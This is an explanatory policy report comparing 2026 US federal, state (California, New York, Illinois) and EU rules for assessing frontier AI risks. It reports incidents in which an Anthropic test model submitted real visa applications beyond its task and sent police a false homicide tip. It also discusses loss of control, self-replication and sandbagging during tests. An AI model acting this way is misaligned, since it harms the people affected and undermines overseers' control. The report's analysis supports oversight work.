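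The administration had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release and that the government had left most open-source developers out of a preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

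### Whether the 2026 scheme is really voluntary

Events soon after the signing cast doubt on the promise of no licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, concludes from these events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

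The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but others reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that the order had in practice created involuntary preapproval. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects that the president controls releases without public rules, clear authority from Congress or guaranteed access to the courts.

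The evidence for pressure is strong, but it does not show how the classified threshold works, because the government used export controls against Anthropic rather than the June order, and the framework did not exist until August. A lab planning its tests would still have learned that a model with strong hacking abilities can lose its market within days, whatever the order says about licensing, and so has a good reason to offer early access.

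### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the name does not mean that the accord covers only systems far beyond human ability.

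According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to:

- put in place "robust internal controls";
- work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls are working;
- set up a committee of the board of directors to review reports from internal and external auditors.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) identifies unintended access to systems as the specific harm and reports that the companies are to protect against it. Such access could include an agent leaving its test environment and entering somebody else's network. Neither news account reports a harm threshold, a list of weapons or a required evaluation.

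An auditor checking a company's controls needs to know what they are meant to prevent. Without a shared definition, the auditor can confirm that a lab follows its own rules, but two labs with very different rules could both pass. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The main addition may be the board committee, which would make it harder for directors to claim they did not know about a failed control.

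Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the same day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents, including the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan, however, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research.

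### The October demand to report incidents

Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to carry out the accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group has no statutory authority. On 9 October it nevertheless declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm.

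Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It describes notification as "not optional" and a "critical national security obligation", but it does not cite a statute, define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or state the consequences of failing to report. Although officials called it a mandate, it is closer to a public demand than a regulation. Companies still have reason to comply because the Force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate them under its own powers.

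The demand came after Anthropic told the government that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, 19 of them in August. The model did not hack the department's systems, and the department processed none of the applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real one. An Anthropic model also sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia.

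A week later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance with a more exact definition. According to Hoefer, a "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator placed on the task or the measures that preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company, but not if its primary cause is an attacker's instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page the agent reads. The guidance separately defines near misses and gives companies channels for sharing both with the three agencies.

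This definition brings back part of the third danger in Biden's order and widens it. To meet the 2023 definition, a model had to be capable of evading control "through means of deception or obfuscation". An agent can now cause a control incident without deceiving anyone, as the one that filled in the visa forms probably did. The 2023 definition described an ability that a lab could look for in advance, but the 2026 guidance covers events and close calls during training and evaluation. It asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before the system resumes work.

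Hoefer thinks such records will give evaluators real behaviour to test for. The records could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when, which might discourage companies from reporting frankly. In November the Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

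### Arguments over the focus on cyberattacks

The case for the June order's narrow focus on cybersecurity is that this danger had most clearly arrived. Mythos had shown what a frontier model could do in the field, and the government already had an agency with the staff and secret knowledge to test for it. Officials can also act on what they find, because somebody can patch a vulnerability that a model discovers during a 30-day review. The Congressional Research Service sees earlier detection of vulnerabilities as a possible benefit. Dangers found in biological testing can't be fixed as quickly.

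The argument against defining covered frontier models by their hacking scores is that those scores are a poor measure of other dangers. A model that gave a novice excellent help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software vulnerabilities would not be covered. Trump's order has no equivalent of the separate biological trigger in Biden's. The Congressional Research Service describes this as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as keeping a model aligned with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. Trump's order leaves biology to state laws like SB 53 and to the labs' own frameworks, neither of which gives a federal agency a reason to test a model before release.

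The incidents behind the October demand strengthen this objection. An agent needs no hacking skill to fill in a public visa form or send the police a false tip. The problem was the agent's tendency to go beyond its task, which a benchmark of cyber capability would not measure. The October guidance addresses such behaviour after it has happened, but the June order still gives the government no way to check a new model for it.

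A proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would widen the focus and end the secrecy. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards required at each level. This system is based on how the government already grades nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, so labs would know before running an evaluation which results would bring stricter rules.

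## What counts as a catastrophic risk under US state law?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, neither of which is in Trump's June order. California wrote the definition first, in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York and Illinois have copied much of it, but their laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 only California's applies.

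Under SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk has to meet six conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. That activity would materially contribute to the harm.
4. More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses would exceed $1 billion.
5. The harm would arise from a single incident.
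6. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

### How far the conditions reach

The act doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no probability threshold. If a lab's staff think there is a one in 10,000 chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic within a year, they have to decide for themselves whether that risk is material. Another lab could decide differently about the same estimate.

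The listed activities include training a model, storing it and using it inside the company, as well as releasing it as a product. A lab that keeps a model's weights on a poorly protected server, for example, creates a risk through storage because somebody could steal them.

Under SB 53, deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be tangible or intangible, so the definition probably covers stolen data as well as wrecked machinery. A fall in share prices does not count. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of equipment and the victim's market value then dropped by $5 billion, the damage would be $300 million, well short of the threshold.

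For weapons, the act counts expert-level help that a model gives to people. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, calls this a relatively high standard (*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). For cyberattacks, the model must act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A criminal who picks the targets, reads the model's suggestions and approves each step is supervising it, so their attack would fall outside this part of the definition, however much damage it did. The same attack would probably count if the criminal gave an AI agent one instruction and left it to work unsupervised. A lab that tested only for what the definition covers would therefore measure how much a model helps people with weapons and how well it can carry out cyberattacks on its own.

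Evading control counts as a cause even without deception or a crime, which makes this cause broader than the equivalent in Biden's order. The harm threshold still applies, so a model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing would not have caused a catastrophe. Its developer would still have good reason to consider the episode when assessing what the model might do next.

### What the exclusions remove

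SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information follows advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request. They advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

The exclusion applies only if the public source gives the information in a "substantially similar form". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), compares a search engine that leads someone to information about deadly pathogens with a model that synthesises the information and guides the person through making a new pathogen. If a model turned 20 published papers into one working plan and then corrected the user's mistakes, its developer would struggle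 to rely on the exclusion, even if every fact in the plan was public. Testers therefore learn more from an uplift trial than from checking whether individual facts are available online.

Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. A company that supplies a model to the US armed forces does not have to assess deaths that the military's lawful operations might cause. The exclusion does not cover foreign governments, state governments or unlawful federal activity.

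The act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to it. Without that condition, the exclusion could have left the definition covering very little, because nearly every AI agent is a model connected to other software, such as a web browser. A model that plans an attack contributes materially even if a separate program sends the commands, but a model that only translated the program's manual probably doesn't. The definition already requires the developer's activities to contribute materially, so this exclusion mainly clarifies that the model's own contribution matters too.

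SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second, slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk, which covers any foundation model from a frontier developer, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations. A safety employee could therefore report a danger from a small model that the company's framework does not have to cover. These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

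### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, used the term "critical harm". This included mass casualties, without specifying how many, and damage of at least $500 million from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with limited human oversight. It also included other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 raised the damage threshold to $1 billion, replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number, and has no catch-all for other harms.

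SB 1047 also used its definition differently. Developers would have had to take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill also required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. A broad definition would have been expensive for companies under those rules. In SB 53, the definition determines what a company must describe and disclose, and the act does not forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

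Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the main complaints against the bill were that it created new liability for harms from AI, required a shutdown capability and made cloud companies check their customers. In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he said "could give the public a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. SB 53 did not solve that problem, because it also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

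The definition changed again while *SB 53* (2025) was before the legislature. The draft that the committee analysed in July 2025 differs greatly from the final law.

| | Draft of July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial damage | More than $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion, to property, not counting lost share value |
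| Grouping of events | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Exclusions | None in the definition | Public information, lawful federal activity, some harm involving other software |

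Legislators broadened the definition by halving the number of victims it requires, but they narrowed almost everything else. They removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct," which would have covered a model that ran a fraud for six months and took $10,000 from each of 150,000 people, for a total of $1.5 billion. Under the final wording, each theft may be a separate incident. A lawyer could still argue that one continuous campaign is a single incident, since the act doesn't define "incident."

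Dropping "assist" from the part on cyberattacks matters more for testing. Under the July draft, a model that helped human hackers would have had a "dangerous capability", which gave labs a reason to measure how much a model helped hackers of different skill levels. Many labs still measure this under their own frameworks, but California's definition no longer gives them a reason to.

The July draft listed four dangerous capabilities separately and defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of large-scale harm involving one of them. In September, legislators moved the list into the definition and merged cyberattacks with other crimes, which left three causes. The final version describes an incident in which a model does something harmful, whereas the draft described what a model can do, which a lab can test for directly. Companies must still explain how they set thresholds for capabilities that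 could pose a catastrophic risk, but they must work out for themselves which capabilities would lead to such an incident.

California will review the act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, starting with recommendations from its Department of Technology by 1 January 2027. The review does not have to cover the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion, or the three causes.

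### How New York and Illinois differ

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It also had a stricter test of causation. Gluck explains that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in causing it.

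Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the earlier text and defines catastrophic risk in California's words, including the exclusions. The change removes the ban on releases but also loosens the required link between model and harm. A model now only has to contribute materially to a disaster, even if the disaster was not the probable result of releasing it.

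A few differences remain in the rest of the law. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while a California framework only has to describe how the company approaches it. Gluck doubts that the choice between "handles" and "approaches" matters much. The words "in detail" could matter more, because New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, which the office could use to tell companies how much detail it expects. The office may also consider requiring further reports. California's legislators removed a similar power for the Attorney General to adjust which developers the act covers.

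New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there. It has no whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendments delayed enforcement until January 2027 and advises developers to use the time to work out whether they are covered and to prepare a framework.

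Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law "closely mirrors" those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As in those laws, catastrophic risk means mass casualties or property damage through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or escape from a developer's control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the state's emergency management agency the role that California gives its Office of Emergency Services.

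The main addition in Illinois is an annual audit. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds nothing equivalent in the California or New York laws. California's drafters dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. New York's legislature passed one, but the final law omitted it after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

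| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Catastrophic risk | Original definition | Same wording | Closely follows California |
| Required outside check | None | None | Annual independent audit |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

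The Illinois auditors will measure a company against its own standards. An auditor should catch a lab that runs only six of the ten biological tests it promised, but a lab that promises two weak tests and runs both can pass. Other states may face the same choice between the two models, since CSIS counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those built on published safety frameworks.

### What a lab has to test

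None of these laws includes a list of required tests. SB 53 works through a set of duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year:

- **Framework:** The company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It has to describe ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the risks from models it uses internally.
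- **Updates:** It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.
- **Disclosure at release:** By the time it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
- **Internal use:** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.
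- **Honesty:** It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

A developer with less revenue doesn't have to publish a framework or disclose a risk assessment, even if its model is just as powerful. Its report at release needs only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require another law.

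For large developers, the duty to test comes almost entirely from the framework. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it assesses capabilities, and then to do what it has described. A framework based on three weeks of expert testing and one based on a short automated quiz could both cover the required subjects. Gluck similarly concludes that neither California's law nor New York's explicitly mandates specific tests, which leaves open how much testing is enough to comply.

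The July 2025 draft would have required companies to disclose more to the public. They would have had to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail," state how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, and disclose how much time and access outside testers received before release. They would also have had to explain any decision to deploy a model that posed a catastrophic risk and make their assessments of internal use public. Legislators removed these requirements, and companies now send summaries about internal use to the state in confidence.

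### Can a company promise too little?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply with the law while promising almost nothing. The group adds that without a required outside check, enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General".

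The law also gives companies a reason to be vague. SB 53 makes it a violation for a lab to break its testing promises, so promising to "consider appropriate evaluations" is much safer than promising a specific test by a specific date. The fines alone are too small to change this incentive. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Publicity and customer trust probably matter more to companies of this size.

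Defenders of the approach answer that nobody yet knows which tests a law should require. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, a test that a legislature chose in 2025 might have measured little of importance by the end of 2026, but companies would still have had to run it.

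A Carnegie Endowment team led by Scott Singer makes the fullest case for SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published in November. They argue that rules made too early can lock in ineffective methods, but delay can leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

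That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but only if the verification works. So far California has relied more on trust than on verification. Its officials receive summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' complaints, and the Attorney General can sue, but the act neither gives them the power to test models themselves nor requires independent testing. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges part of the problem, calling on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in frameworks as something the state has yet to decide. Some of the people who worked on it have since moved to organisations with a stake in that decision. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, went to Anthropic, another writer went to California's Office of Emergency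 Services, and an adviser went to OpenAI.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of not doing what its framework promised, in February and September 2026. The February complaint predates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which was published in May. The September complaint is about that framework. OpenAI says in the framework that it will assess each new model for cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and place the model in one of three risk tiers in each area.

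OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the accompanying reports gave a risk tier in any category. The Midas Project counts at least three violations of SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules but must then follow them.

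OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and placed Astra at that framework's highest level for cyberattacks. The company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

This answer is more convincing for some dangers than for others. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI published a result for cyberattacks, though not as one of the promised tiers. But the Midas Project points out that the framework does not include an assessment of loss of control, which is one of the three causes in California's definition. The missing tier for harmful manipulation may matter less in California, because SB 53 defines a framework as a company's protocols for catastrophic risks, and manipulation is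 not among the listed causes.

If OpenAI assessed loss of control as promised but did not publish a summary, it may have breached its duty to disclose. If it never made the assessment, it may have failed to follow its framework. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework.

Only the Attorney General can bring a case, so the Midas Project cannot take its complaint to court under SB 53. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The company could also drop the risk tiers for future models if it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

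## What is a "systemic risk" in EU law, and what must be assessed because of it?

The EU's rules for frontier models cover manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include threats to elections and civil rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It applies to these companies wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad and contains no figures. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

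### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as models improve. The word "specific" also seems to exclude dangers that weaker models pose just as much. For example, models could write convincing spam years ago, so it would be hard to call spam specific to the most advanced models, even if a new model produced much more of it.

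The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model with hundreds of millions of users could have a significant impact through its reach even if each user lost very little. Because the list of effects includes fundamental rights, a risk can be systemic even if nobody would die or lose money. The effects can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider can't ignore a harm on the grounds that it has already begun.

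Finally, the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build products on a model. A flaw in one model can pass into the software of thousands of companies. This phrase fits an unreliable model better than a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, since a disease doesn't spread through a value chain. But recital 110, the Act's explanation of systemic risks, mentions lower barriers to developing weapons, so the legislators clearly had such cases in mind.

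The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The closest indication of scale is also in recital 110, which mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community. Unlike California's definition, the EU's does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so many small thefts could count together.

### How a model comes under the rules

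A general-purpose model can come under the systemic-risk rules in two ways, according to *Article 51*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The model may have high-impact capabilities, as measured by benchmarks and other technical tools. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of such models.

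To make this easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations in total. A company can estimate that figure before training starts. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a provider can then argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

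The definition concerns the most advanced models, but the presumption relies on a fixed threshold, 10^25, that more models pass every year. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold, but its guidance, last updated in July 2026, still gives 10^25.

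The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that used less computing power than the threshold. This partly answers Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 could miss small but dangerous models. But the Commission couldn't designate a tool that only designs proteins, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

### What Article 55 requires

Once a model falls under the rules, its provider has four duties, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces:

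1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, from the model's development, release or use;
3. track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office;
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

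The Act therefore requires testing directly, unlike SB 53. An EU provider that promised very little in its own framework would still have to run state-of-the-art evaluations. But the Act does not specify which evaluations to run or how good the results must be.

Providers can use the Code to show that they meet these duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request). Providers that follow neither the Code nor such a standard must show the Commission that they have adequate alternatives. The Act's July 2026 amendment kept that option, according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

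Signing the Code makes enforcement more predictable for a provider, because the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories are keeping to the Code. It does not create a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume the provider is complying. Article 55 gives that presumption only to providers that follow a harmonised standard, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it calls it a presumption of conformity.

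### The four risks every signatory must assess

Thirteen experts led the drafting of the whole Code, which also has chapters on transparency and copyright. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants contributed over 1,600 written submissions in three rounds of consultation. Only the chapter on safety and security deals with systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess, whatever its model is for:

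| Risk | What the Code covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or much more harmful |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

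The wording affects which tests a lab needs. The CBRN and cyber entries both cover models that lower the barriers for attackers and models that make attacks worse. A lab that measured only how much its model helped novices would miss the risk of a trained biologist using it to make a more dangerous pathogen. Unlike California's definition, the cyber entry also applies when a human hacker directs every step.

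The Code's definition of loss of control doesn't require any deaths or damage. The Code lists possible causes, including self-replication, deception and resistance to having goals changed. For manipulation, it emphasizes long conversations and people who can't reasonably tell that a model is influencing them. Testing only single messages would therefore measure that risk poorly.

### The search for other risks

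Signatories can't stop at these four. They must also look for other systemic risks by the following procedure:

1. The provider lists risks that could come from its model and might be systemic. It starts from the five areas in the Act's definition and takes account of past incidents, near misses, information about similar models and anything relevant from the AI Office.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The Code suggests 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors to consider, from automating AI research to colluding with other models.
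3. It decides which of the risks are systemic, and assesses those as well.

Providers must draw on examples for their lists that include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment, animal welfare, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. The examples also include sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent.

Suppose thousands of employers use a model to screen job applicants, and it favours men. The provider would have to consider discrimination for its list of systemic risks, then ask whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the value chain. The risk plainly meets the last condition, because the model's bias reaches employers through their screening tools. But if a much weaker model showed the same bias, the provider could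 conclude that the risk wasn't specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it off the list. The provider would have to describe its process to the AI Office, which could disagree.

Providers must therefore search for extra risks, but what they find depends heavily on their own judgement. They also have a financial reason to find none, because they must evaluate each extra risk, set criteria for it and defend their conclusions.

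### How a provider must assess each risk

For each risk, a signatory writes scenarios in which the harm could happen and gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as expert interviews and databases of past incidents. The signatory also tests the model and works out how the scenarios might unfold. The Code calls this last step "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity, but the result is a threat model in the sense used for other safety frameworks.

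The provider must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It can give a range of probabilities and a sum in euros, or rate the risk as "moderate" or "critical". The Code allows a provider to choose a monetary figure like California's $1 billion but does not require one.

Model evaluations must be at least state of the art and cover what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. They must include open-ended testing, so a lab can't rely only on fixed question sets for dangers it has already thought of. Other possible methods include uplift trials, simulations and "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a bad trait so that researchers can study it. The results must be reproducible and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The Code describes at least 20 business days of testing as suitable for most risks and methods, and gives a relevant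 PhD or three years' experience in the field as examples of the qualifications evaluators should have.

**Elicitation** means bringing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. A dangerous model can look harmless if testers give up too early. Testers must at least match the skill of the attackers in the provider's own scenarios. If a scenario involves a group that would retrain a stolen model so it stops refusing requests, the testers must try that too. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test.

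**Outside evaluators.** Independent experts must also test the model, with adequate time and access. A provider may skip this if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the provider must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay them from publishing their findings by more than 30 business days.

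For the four named risks, the provider must set measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. It must explain how it uses these tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in the tests, safeguards that fail and improvements to the model after testing. For other risks, such as discrimination, it can use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. This may mean restricting the model, delaying it or withdrawing it if it is already on sale.

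This goes further than SB 53, which has no such ban, but the provider decides what "acceptable" means. The provider could also loosen a tier later, because the Code lets it update its framework if it records how and why it made the change and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. This weakens CSET's argument that setting the criteria in advance at least prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance when a release is near.

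### The report to the AI Office

The provider sets out all this in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the day the model goes on sale. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which it would no longer hold. It includes all relevant test results, a description of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

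The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These could show, for example, that a model scored badly on a biology test because a software fault cut off its answers, which would not be visible in a table of scores. The AI Office can ask for more samples. If the Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim report first. Providers normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

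The public sees much less, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny of the companies' methods. Under the Code, the AI Office receives more evidence than any US state does, but most of it may never reach independent researchers.

### When a lighter assessment is enough

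A provider can do less if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. It makes this comparison separately for each risk, and three conditions apply:

- it foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the new model scores no higher than the old one on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
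- it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Such a model doesn't need outside evaluators, and if it qualifies for every risk, the provider doesn't have to send updates every six months. This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already been through the full process. It will rarely help with a new flagship, because companies usually sell flagships on their higher scores.

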